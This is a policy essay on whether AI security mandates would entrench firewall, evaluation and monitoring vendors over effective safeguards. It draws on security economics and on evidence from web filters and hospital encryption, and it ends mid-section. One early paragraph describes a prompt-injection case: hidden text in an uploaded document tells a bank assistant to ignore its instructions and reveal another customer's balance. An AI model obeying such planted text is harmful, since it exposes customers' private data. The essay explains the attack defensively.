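# Whether AI security mandates would entrench incumbent vendors over effective safeguards

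## What are AI security mandates, and what would companies buy to meet them?

An AI security mandate is a binding rule, in a law or purchasing contract, that requires a company to protect, test, audit or monitor an AI system. Governments have only begun to write such rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the developers of the largest AI models, and the European Union has gained the power to enforce its AI Act against them. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that invites developers to cooperate voluntarily. Companies that lack the staff to comply on their own will pay for help, so mandates also create customers for firms that sell protection, tests and audits.

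If a regulator orders a bank to secure a customer-service assistant that runs on a model rented from a developer, the bank will probably buy a defence from a supplier and keep the paperwork for the next inspection. The bank will then have complied and the supplier will have revenue, but nobody will have had to measure how many attacks the defence stops, which determines whether the bank's customers are safer.

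Two things can go wrong. The bank may buy a checkbox product, one that satisfies the requirement whether or not it reduces harm. The rule may also cause entrenchment, giving vendors who were already in the market when it took effect a lasting advantage for reasons unrelated to quality. Either problem can occur without the other. A rule might drive every bank in the country to one old supplier whose product is excellent, or it might let in forty new vendors whose products are all ineffective.

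### What is for sale

An AI firewall, also sold as "guardrails", is software that screens what enters and leaves an AI model and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Suppose a fraudster uploads a document to the bank's assistant with a line in white text that tells the model to ignore its instructions and reveal another customer's balance. This is called prompt injection. The firewall scans the document before the model reads it and blocks it if it resembles an attack. It also scans the reply and blocks it if it contains somebody else's account number. Either decision can be wrong, and the bank may get no complaint about a missed attack, although customers complain when the firewall wrongly blocks them.

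An evaluation vendor is an outside body that tests a model or audits its developer's safety practices. A tester hired by the bank would spend a couple of weeks attacking the assistant and hand over a list of the attacks that worked. An auditor would read the bank's records to check whether staff followed its written policy, but staff could follow the policy perfectly while the assistant leaked account balances. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats testing, auditing and verification as closely related forms of third-party assessment. All three are attractive because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than a company reviewing itself, and bring expertise it may lack.

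A monitoring tool records what an AI system does in use and raises alarms. If the bank lets its assistant issue refunds, the tool logs each one. When the assistant approves forty refunds to a single account in one night, the tool alerts an employee, who shuts the function off. This protection depends on the employee, but the bank would satisfy a rule about logging even if nobody read the log.

### Who does the buying

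When a bank uses an AI model that another company trained, the bank is the user and the other company is the developer. Rules on developers create quite different buyers from rules on users, and most public argument about AI regulation concerns only developers.

Developers of the largest models are few, rich and technically strong, and they usually know more about their own models than any vendor does. A mandate on them mostly creates demand for outside evaluators, because developers cannot evaluate themselves independently. Most companies that use AI, such as banks, hospitals, retailers and town councils, cannot look inside the models they rent. They would buy tools that work around the model, such as a firewall or monitoring software, and perhaps a yearly test. They are also much less able than developers to judge what they have bought.

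In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act that drew the same line between developing AI models and using them. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years while leaving state laws on use and deployment alone. John Carberry of the security company Xcape told ClearanceJobs that this would shelter developers and leave the businesses downstream exposed to local compliance demands. He advised those businesses to audit their deployment pipelines and set up "robust logging and baseline tracking". The advice may be sound, but it comes from a security company, and it is close to a list of products to buy for a legal duty that does not yet exist.

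### The federal order and the federal customer

The newest federal measure, Executive Order 14409, places no binding requirements on AI developers. President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under its third section, a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) must develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and the NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers may volunteer a model for the decision, and may give the government up to 30 days' access before they release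 it to other trusted partners. Under another clause, none of this authorises mandatory licensing. According to The Next Web, the White House announced in August that the voluntary framework was complete but declined to reveal its contents; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Other parts of the order are binding, but only on federal agencies. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must issue binding directives on defending government systems and expand programmes that give agencies AI-enabled defensive tools. These measures create demand for AI that protects computers rather than software that protects AI, though the same security firms may well offer both.

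The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the distinction between voluntary and mandatory will not last, because the government also buys AI. Tillipman describes three ways the voluntary can become mandatory. First, Congress can write a purchasing standard, as it did with Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that their products conformed, and other large buyers started asking for the same document, so the federal purchasing rule reshaped the commercial market. Second, the White House can act without Congress by issuing an executive order, which leads to a budget-office memorandum and then a contract clause. The Department of Energy has already adopted such a clause under an earlier order against "woke AI". The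 clause covers subcontractors at every tier, and the department treats compliance as material to winning a contract and getting paid. Third, and least visibly, an agency can give bidders a better score for taking part in the voluntary process, without any rule requiring them to, and participation later becomes a minimum requirement.

A prime contractor that certifies compliance to the government can face liability under the False Claims Act if a failure further down its supply chain makes the certification false. This gives it a strong reason to require incident reporting and audit cooperation in its suppliers' contracts. A software firm that has never dealt with the federal government may therefore have to meet a federal security requirement because one of its customers is a federal contractor.

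Tillipman's precedents are good ones. The cloud-security programme FedRAMP began as guidance, became in practice a requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and then became statute. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, CMMC, grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information and now appears as a clause in defence contracts. But both became binding, and the essay includes no example of a voluntary framework that didn't. The process can also be slow; by Tillipman's own account, industry resistance narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years. The precedents show that the frontier-model framework could become binding, but not whether or when it will.

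The essay's discussion of buyers is the part most relevant to the question of weak products. Agency purchasing staff generally cannot assess a frontier model themselves because they lack the test environments, classified threat information and expertise. Tillipman therefore expects them to give weight to a developer's statement that its model has been through the government's process, even though the "covered" label marks a model as dangerous and is not a seal of approval.

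No vendor currently profits from this testing because the government does it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reported more than 40 model assessments by May 2026. Private evaluators would become involved if the government adopted Tillipman's remedy for the secrecy, which is to publish a common method and accredit outside assessors to apply it. That would probably make the standard more trustworthy, but it would also create a list of approved firms, which could become entrenched.

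### What binds developers, and what may

American developers face actual penalties under state law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the statutes in California, New York and Illinois. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve their heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois, the most recent, will require these larger developers to publish a framework that sets out how they identify catastrophic risks and secure unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft or tampering. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. California's law has been in force since January 2026. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January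 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later. Fines under the Illinois act are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The EU's AI Act has gone further on security. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the EU's public criteria for classifying AI with the classified American threshold. Any vendor can build a service around the European criteria, but only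 firms with security clearances could hope to build one around the NSA's.

The draft Great American AI Act never became law, but the part relevant here has moved into another bill. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* identifies the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for one piece of the draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, with three sponsors from each party, and referred to two House committees the same day. It had gone no further by early September. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

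The bill still deserves attention because it is the most detailed federal proposal for making developers buy outside scrutiny. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private, federally licensed body with access to the developer's unredacted records at any time. Each violation could cost $1 million a day. The bill would stop states from adding new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would let them regulate how businesses use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, a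 group that promotes audits of frontier developers, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

### Products, processes and results

A security rule can require a product, a process or a result. PCI DSS, the security standard that card companies impose on businesses handling payment cards, is partly a product rule because it has long required firewalls and anti-virus software. A process rule requires an activity such as testing, logging or writing a plan. A result-based rule sets the performance a company must show and lets it choose the tools. The AI rules fall into these types as follows.

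| Rule | Whom it binds | Standing in December 2026 | What the duty names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, frontier section | Agencies; developers may volunteer | Signed, voluntary for developers | Process: pre-release access and testing |
| California, New York and Illinois acts | Developers of the largest models | Enacted; main Illinois duties start in 2028 | Process: publish a framework, report incidents |
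| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Mostly process; "adequate" cybersecurity is a loose result |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Developers spending $1 billion or more | Bill, not law | Process: framework and annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developers spending $10 billion or more | Bill, not law | Result, in the opinion of an IVO |

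None of these rules specifies a product, and no legislature in the table has required companies to install an AI firewall. Vendors who claim that the law requires one are overstating current law. Auditors come closest to having guaranteed sales, because a company cannot perform an independent audit of itself.

Firewall and monitoring vendors would depend on companies buying products to comply with process rules, which is quite likely to happen. A company that must show an inspector that it guards its AI system can describe its engineering practices at length or show a licence for a recognised tool, and showing the licence is quicker. Contract clauses speed this up, because a prime contractor with a thousand suppliers wants a short answer from each that it can record in a spreadsheet.

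The one result-based duty would still depend on expert judgement rather than measurement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels" of mitigation, which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Nobody can count such incidents the way an insurer counts burglaries, and the bill's definition gives no unit for the benefits. The developer would therefore be buying an expert's opinion, though that opinion might be excellent.

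### Vendor entrenchment is not developer entrenchment

The familiar complaint that AI regulation protects the big AI companies has some force. ClearanceJobs also quotes Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs, who observes that a large company can assign a compliance team with little effect on production, while the same duties take a far bigger share of a small company's costs. Large developers also help to shape the rules. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the blueprint's central proposal as writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, then blocking the states from legislating.

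Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act answer the complaint with thresholds. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the bill targets a "handful of companies", not startups. That is a reasonable answer about developers, but it doesn't address the vendor market and might make it worse. If only a handful of companies must hire an IVO, each IVO has few possible customers, and the few IVOs that get licences early could dominate the market for years. The sponsors seem to have anticipated some of this, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the state of the IVO market and its independence from the AI industry.

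The interests of the two groups can even conflict. A law that requires audits could be tough on OpenAI, which would have to pay for them, while providing income to the firms that audit it.

### Why have mandates at all

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the case for mandates by arguing that a voluntary regime cannot bind a developer who does not want to be bound. The companies now cooperating may change their minds, and a reckless or hostile one would never have joined. The essay adds that cybersecurity is an unusually good place to start making rules, because tests can show fairly objectively whether a vulnerability exists and whether the model exploits it.

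That last point is right about dangerous models but does not apply to safeguards. Evaluators can test whether a model can break into a given system by setting it the task and watching. To test whether a firewall will protect a bank, they have to predict attacks that people have not yet thought of, against an assistant the bank will have changed by then. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Under a mandate, companies must buy from the available vendors by the deadline, even if that problem has not been solved.

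Swift was more bluntly sceptical, predicting that companies required to publish a safety framework would issue conservative statements that they try to do well, with no effect on how they work. That may be too gloomy, since the state laws also require developers to follow the frameworks they publish and penalise those that don't. But the penalties also give companies a reason to promise little. A bank choosing a firewall has the same incentive, because the legally safest purchase is the one an inspector will recognise.

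## Why would a company buy protection that does not protect it?

Even a careful, competent company can buy useless protection. It often cannot tell a good product from a bad one, and much of the damage from an attack falls on outsiders who have no say in the purchase. A well-known product is also useful as an excuse, even if it stops no attacks. Economists and security engineers have studied these problems since about 2001, mostly in firewalls, anti-virus software and cash machines, and most of their reasoning also applies to AI safeguards.

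### When only the seller knows

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market. *Security Economics* (Moore, 2024) gives an example. A town has 20 used cars for sale that look identical. Ten are good and worth $2,000 each, and ten are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. The owners know which is which but the buyers don't, so no sensible buyer will offer more than the average, $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price. Buyers work out that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $1,000. The good cars go unsold, although buyers would pay $2,000 for a car they knew to be good.

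*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) used this theory to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. *A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) gives the example of the Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker advertised approval from French intelligence, but reviewers at Tweakers.net found that it had no self-destruct feature, that anyone could bypass the password, and that it didn't encrypt the data. Schneier, a professional cryptographer, wrote that he had no idea whether a rival stick from Kingston was any better, because the manufacturers all cite the same algorithms and make the same claims.

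A secure USB stick takes longer to design and test, costs more and usually does less, so it loses on everything a shopper can see. Schneier thinks the same thing happened to network firewalls. More than a hundred competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the ones that won were easy to install and didn't annoy people. Magazine reviews were little help, since many reviewers measured how many packets of data a firewall could process per second, which is easy to measure but has nothing to do with security. Similarly, a bank comparing AI firewalls can see the price and the delay each one adds, but not the attacks it would let through.

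Professional buyers do not seem to do much better than shoppers. For Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), the consultant Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 people, about half of them corporate security chiefs. Of all the interviewees, 90% saw a problem with how well security products work. One security chief said, "we buy it, and then we cross our fingers". A technology chief guessed that 80% of organisations only want to meet a compliance objective and don't really check whether a tool works, while 1% test it fully, and other interviewees broadly agreed. The security vendor Garrison Technology paid for Hubback's time, so the percentages deserve some caution.

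Not testing can be rational, though. A telecoms security chief told Hubback that each detailed set of tests costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Few companies will spend that much to check a product that costs less.

### When the seller doesn't know either

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, agrees that buyers are in the dark but denies that sellers can see any better. A homeowner can test a gate by kicking it. A burglar alarm beeps when its owner sets it, but the beep is no evidence that the alarm will reduce burglaries. Hiring a burglar to find out wouldn't settle the matter, because the next burglar will look for whatever gap the hired one missed. The manufacturer has the same difficulty. Grigg sorts markets by who knows the quality of the goods:

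| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary goods | Lemons, such as used cars |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes", such as insurance, where customers know their own risks best | Silver bullets, such as security |

A silver bullet is a product that people call effective without a rational basis for the claim. Its seller may sincerely believe it works.

Anderson blamed the lemons problem, but arithmetic in the same 2001 paper supports Grigg's case. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each takes on average a billion hours of testing to show up. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug in that time. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. Anderson's paper mistakenly gives 100,000 and 10%, ten times the correct figures. The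 numbers are illustrative, but they show how a conscientious vendor could test its product extensively and still not know whether it would withstand an attack.

Buyers who cannot judge quality look for signals instead. Grigg borrows here from the economist Michael Spence, who studied how employers hire people whose ability they cannot observe. Employers look at degrees, and they keep trusting them as long as nothing they see contradicts that belief. But a degree separates able applicants from the rest only if able people find it easier to get. *Cybersecurity is not a market for lemons*, which Dhiman wrote with the Venture in Security blog, lists the signals that security buyers use, including the vendor's investors, its founders' military background, the customer logos on its website and the size of its conference booth. None of these is obviously easier to get for a vendor whose product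 works, so by Spence's test they are poor signals.

Buyers rarely learn from experience that their protection doesn't work, because serious breaches are rare. Grigg compares Barings, a bank that collapsed after one breach, with Visa, which has millions of small breaches every year. Barings looked perfectly secure until the day it failed, while Visa has enough breaches to learn which of its defences work.

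Grigg then explains why companies end up buying the same security products. Suppose three banks each use a different product and one of them has a breach. The other two can reassure their customers that they use something else. The bad publicity may cost the victim more than the theft did, and a bank can avoid it only by owning whatever its rivals own. The three banks therefore end up with the same set of products, which everybody starts to call best practice. After that, no bank wants to change the set, because dropping a product invites blame at the next breach, and adding a better one puts pressure on rivals to buy it too. Those rivals may find it cheaper to ridicule the new product.

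Which products get into the set depends a good deal on luck and timing. Incumbent vendors can therefore gain a lasting advantage without a mandate, so a later mandate would not be responsible for all of it. But a mandate can entrench the advantage. In Grigg's account, regulators learn each company's private practices, combine them into a framework and give it back to the whole industry, and compulsory audits have the same effect. Meanwhile, attackers adapt. American banking regulators began to insist on "two-factor" login in late 2004. Within a year, before the banks had agreed on how to implement it, attackers could bypass it from inside the customer's browser.

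These are hypotheses supported by anecdotes, and Grigg concedes that the distinction between lemons and silver bullets may not be real. The claim that nobody can judge security also looks too strong, because someone with enough data can apparently learn something about it. Moore explains that simple comparisons are misleading because valuable targets spend more on security and also attract more attacks. But he cites one study that accounted for the timing of the spending and for differences between industries, and it found fewer incidents at firms with more countermeasures.

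AI firewall vendors probably fall somewhere between the two models. They know how their product performs on the attacks they have collected, and the buyer doesn't, but neither knows how it will perform on next month's attacks. The right policy depends on whether the buyer's ignorance or the shared ignorance is the bigger problem. A government can make vendors disclose what they know, but where nobody knows, a disclosure rule will produce very little until somebody pays for new measurements.

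### Losses that fall on other people

A company that knew exactly what every product did might still not buy an effective one. If a bank's AI assistant leaks account details, much of the harm falls on customers, who had no part in choosing the firewall. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality.

Anderson's best example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend it well.

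Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might gladly pay $100 for anti-virus software but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using the machine to attack Amazon. Large companies make the same calculation about protecting other people's data. Moore notes that when the credit bureau Equifax lost the records of 143 million people in 2017, the breach harmed those people, other financial institutions and the American government, whose employees with security clearances were among the victims.

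This is the standard argument for mandates, and it is a good one. Schneier (2004), in *Security and Compliance*, welcomed the American privacy and accounting laws of the time, despite finding them vague and imperfect, because fear of fines and lawsuits would make companies count losses they could otherwise ignore. But a fine only gives a company a reason to do whatever avoids the fine, so whether it reduces the outsiders' losses depends on what the regulator accepts as compliance.

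### Buying an excuse

The person who chooses a company's security product also has their own job to protect. Grigg quotes Anderson as saying that managers often buy products they know to be poor from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong. Anderson adds that corporate lawyers call this "due diligence". Several of Hubback's interviewees mentioned the saying that nobody gets fired for buying IBM. One banking security chief said that regulators "will be satisfied if you buy the industry standard products".

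In the 2004 essay, Schneier wanted companies to be able to answer a lawsuit by saying that they follow industry-standard processes and keep improving them. A company that took reasonable care and had bad luck deserves some defence. But the same defence is just as useful to a company whose standard product does nothing, unless the court or regulator asks what the product does.

### A worked example

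An invented example shows how these motives interact. A firm has a 10% chance of an AI security incident each year. An incident would cost the firm $1 million, and would cost society as a whole, including the firm, $5 million. A checkbox product costs $50,000 a year and cuts the chance to 9%. An effective product costs $200,000 a year and cuts it to 4%. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the price of the product gives these yearly costs:

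| Purchase | Chance of incident | Cost to the firm | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Checkbox product | 9% | $140,000 | $500,000 |
| Effective product | 4% | $240,000 | $400,000 |

The last column counts the price as a real cost, assuming the vendor spends it on making and running the product. It excludes fines, which transfer money without using up resources.

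With no mandate, the firm buys nothing, because that option has the lowest figure in the firm's column, $100,000. The effective product would save society $100,000 a year, but the firm would be $140,000 worse off and most of the benefit would go to other people.

Now suppose a regulator requires AI protection and accepts either product. A firm without one faces an expected fine of $100,000 a year (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught). Buying nothing would now cost the firm $200,000, so it buys the checkbox product, which brings its total cost to $140,000. The cost to society is still $500,000, because the product costs $50,000 and prevents $50,000 of expected damage. If the product were priced at $80,000, the firm would still buy it, and society would be $30,000 worse off than with no mandate.

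Even if the regulator made the fine ten times larger, the firm would still buy the checkbox product, because both products avoid the fine and the checkbox product remains $100,000 cheaper for the firm overall.

If only the effective product qualifies, the outcome depends on the size of the fine. With an expected fine of $100,000, the firm still buys nothing, because its expected cost is $200,000, compared with $240,000 if it complies. Once the expected fine exceeds $140,000, the firm buys the effective product and the cost to society falls to $400,000. A mandate therefore helps in this example if the regulator can tell the products apart and the expected fine exceeds the extra cost of the effective one. Regulators can raise a fine fairly easily, but telling the products apart is much harder, and the buyers could not do it either. Moore points out that security rules generally cover inputs,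 such as controls and procedures, because nobody can measure security the way an inspector measures pollution.

If the firm instead had to bear the full $5 million itself, for example through legal liability, its costs would match society's. It would then buy the effective product without a mandate, provided it could tell the two products apart. If it can't, the used-car problem comes back. Suppose half the products on the market are effective and they all look alike. A product picked at random would cut the chance of an incident to 6.5% on average, which is worth $175,000 to the firm. The effective vendor needs $200,000 to stay in business, so it leaves the market. Only checkbox products remain, and the firm will pay no more than $50,000 for one. With these numbers, at least 60% of the products would have to be effective for the effective vendors to stay in business.

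A mandate can make things worse than before if complying with it reduces a firm's liability. Suppose a larger firm can tell the products apart and would bear $3.5 million of the $5 million loss itself. With no mandate, it buys the effective product, which costs it $340,000 a year in total, compared with $350,000 for buying nothing. Then the regulator requires firms to buy either product, and courts begin to treat compliance as a defence, which halves the firm's own losses and leaves the victims with the rest. The firm switches to the checkbox product because it now costs $207,500 a year in total, compared with $270,000 for the effective one. The annual cost to society rises from $400,000 to $500,000.

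Moore warns that a minimum standard may discourage companies from doing more than the minimum. In this example, the fine alone would not have that effect, because the larger firm would still buy the effective product. It downgrades because compliance also works as an excuse. Something similar may happen in practice. Anderson's *Economics and Security Resource Page* summarises a study of health-care firms by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, which found that security measures worked less well when regulation forced them on a firm than when the firm chose them.

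None of these results depends on which vendor is the incumbent. Certification may cost small vendors proportionately more, which could favour incumbents, but that effect would be separate from the results in the table.

### An experiment with hidden quality

In the used-car story, buyers at least know roughly what share of the cars are lemons. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could learn that share from experience. Each of the 330 people recruited online made 30 decisions: whether a patch of skin was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. The good systems were right about 90% of the time and the lemons about 15%. Participants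 earned money for correct answers and were told after each decision whether it was right. The pool of systems changed every round, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

Participants who had no information about the systems chose lemons about as often as if they had picked at random. Their estimates of how many lemons there were hardly improved over the 30 rounds. They used the AI systems too little when most were good and too much when most were bad.

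Other participants could see an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, much as a real product might do well on a benchmark and badly in use. These participants chose better than the uninformed group, but did not use AI more often. They earned about 36 more coins per task, out of a possible 300, when three systems in ten were lemons, and 24 more when six were. When nine were lemons, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

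This is partly because seven of the eight high-scoring systems are good when the pool has three lemons, but only one of the four is good when it has nine. Participants also made poorer use of the scores when lemons were common.

A certificate for AI firewalls would work rather like that accuracy score. Even an imperfect certificate would help buyers avoid bad products if most vendors sell decent ones, but it would be much less useful if a mandate had already filled the market with products made only to satisfy it, and many of them passed the test. This is a reason to worry about governments setting a purchase deadline before a good test exists, since the deadline could fill the market with such products and make the later test less useful.

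A final group of 30 people could identify with certainty the one good system in a pool with nine lemons. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it, and lost an average of 147 coins by relying on their own judgement. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but the experiment did not test which of these applied. The invented firm above might likewise not buy an effective product even if it could recognise one.

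The experiment only loosely resembles how a bank buys security. Prices were fixed, the participants were not professional buyers, and there were no real vendors, who would respond to the scores. Dhiman complains that security companies tune their products to published tests without making them more effective, which in the experiment would amount to giving more lemons a high score. Unlike most companies, the participants also learned at once when an AI system had failed them. A bank whose firewall misses an attack may not find out for months, if ever.

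## Have required security products made their buyers safer?

Governments and card companies have required security measures for about twenty years, so there should be evidence on whether the buyers became safer. The ideal test would be to pick a thousand companies at random, force half of them to buy a product, and count the break-ins in each half. Regulators do not write rules that way, so researchers mostly compare companies that bought a product with companies that didn't.

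Those two groups differ in other ways, a problem statisticians call selection. As Moore pointed out, valuable targets buy more protection and also attract more attacks, which can make a good product look useless. Careful companies also buy more protection, but they would have had fewer break-ins anyway, so a product can seem to work when it does nothing.

### Filters for websites

The closest precedent for a rule about AI firewalls is a rule about web application firewalls, which screen requests to a website and block those that look like attacks. For example, an attacker might type database code into a shop's search box, hoping that the site will run it and reveal the customer list. The firewall has to block that request while letting through a customer who types a name into the same box.

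Requirement 6.6 of PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, gave companies a reason to buy these filters. It became compulsory after 30 June 2008 and let a business either pay specialists to review its application code for common flaws or install a filter. A review lets programmers remove flaws, while a filter leaves them in place and tries to block attackers. Ristic (2008), in *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*, thought companies needed both but predicted that most would choose the filter, because a code review was slow and expensive. Although Ristic made a living from these filters, he warned of a "slight danger" that companies would buy and install them without actively using them. He wanted the standard to prescribe continuous use, as it already did for intrusion detection systems.

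Four years later Lane (2012), in *Pragmatic WAF Management*, reported for the research firm Securosis that "far too many" companies had installed a filter only to pass the compliance check. Lane describes how even a decent filter can start to block real customers if nobody updates its list of approved requests each time programmers change the website, which may be several times a week. Running a filter well also takes knowledge of fraud, attack methods and the application itself, which one person seldom has. One administrator left a filter in learning mode, in which it treats whatever traffic it sees as normal, while hired testers attacked the site, so it learned to accept the attacks.

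Lane blamed management more than technology, and thought that a correctly run filter made a website much harder to attack. If Lane is right, a product bought to pass an audit isn't necessarily a bad one. Two companies can buy the same filter, and it may protect one while only helping the other pass its audit. The card companies' rule could make both buy the filter but did little to make either hire someone to run it.

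Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software disclosed in December 2021, shows how much the settings matter. OWASP CRS, an open-source project, writes rules for these filters and offers them at several levels of strictness. According to its *How CRS contributes to PCI DSS compliance*, the strictest level blocked Log4Shell attacks before the project had written a rule for them, while the less strict levels needed a new rule. But some of the strictest rules also block a lot of legitimate traffic, and companies that get tired of the complaints may remove those rules altogether.

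Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS has no longer offered the choice. Requirement 6.4.2 obliges businesses to protect public-facing web applications with "an automated technical solution" that continually detects and prevents attacks. A separate requirement covers secure coding, so companies now need both, as Ristic wanted. Requiring continual detection also partly meets his demand for continuous use. An assessor can easily confirm that a filter is running, but has to read its exceptions to judge whether it is likely to stop many attacks. OWASP CRS advises auditors to check that exceptions are narrow and have written reasons.

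All of this evidence is practitioner testimony. Ristic made a prediction, Lane reported what people in the trade had seen, and OWASP CRS makes the rules it recommends. None of them counted idle filters or compared break-ins at businesses that bought a filter with those at businesses that chose a code review. Selection would have biased even that comparison, since a company willing to pay for a long code review probably takes security more seriously in general.

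### Encryption and lost laptops

The evidence from hospitals is better because an industry database records which security software American hospitals use, and volunteers have compiled public lists of data breaches. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, requires hospitals to protect patient data but does not specify which technologies to buy, so the hospital studies cover products bought under general legal pressure. Most AI security mandates would probably create the same kind of pressure.

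*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Encryption scrambles files so that only someone with the key can read them, yet hospitals that used it were more likely to have a publicised data loss. In an average year, 1.9% of hospitals had such a loss, and encryption software was associated with an increase of about 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65).

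Selection explains part of the original gap. When Miller and Tucker adjusted only for state and year, hospitals with encryption had a risk 1.2 points higher than those without it. The gap halved when they also adjusted for each hospital's size, patients and pay, and fell to 0.4 points when they included its other software. These adjustments removed two thirds of the gap, and adjusting for differences the database doesn't record might remove more.

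To separate the effect of encryption from a hospital's underlying risk, Miller and Tucker used differences in state law. By the end of 2008, 40 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals or other companies to tell people when their data was lost. Of these 41 laws, 26 excused a company if the data was encrypted, even if the thief also had the key. Hospitals in those places had an extra reason to buy encryption that was unrelated to how tempting their data was to thieves. When Miller and Tucker used this difference, encryption was still associated with more losses. They also checked states with such an exemption whose laws did not apply to hospitals, and found no extra encryption there. The method assumes that nothing else changed hospitals' risk when the exemptions came in, but it is a serious attempt to rule out selection.

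The extra losses came from missing equipment and fraud by insiders, not from theft. Miller and Tucker speculate that staff took less care of laptops they believed were safe, and that managers who had guarded against outsiders neglected to control who inside the hospital could see the data. In 2006 somebody stole a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's vehicle. The records were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

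These results do not show that encryption harmed patients. A lost laptop counts as a data loss even if nobody can read what is on it. The hospital survey also recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, so one that encrypted a single database counted the same as one that encrypted everything. But the exemptions had the same weakness, because a company that encrypted its data could qualify even if it lost the key along with the laptop.

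### Symbolic adoption

An unused filter is an example of symbolic adoption, installing a safeguard for appearance or compliance without making it part of daily work. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, compare this to putting a burglar-alarm sticker on a house with no alarm. They asked whether symbolic adoption explains why hospitals kept having breaches while they kept buying security products. Their data cover more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. The average hospital had one of the listed security technologies in 2005 and more than four in 2012.

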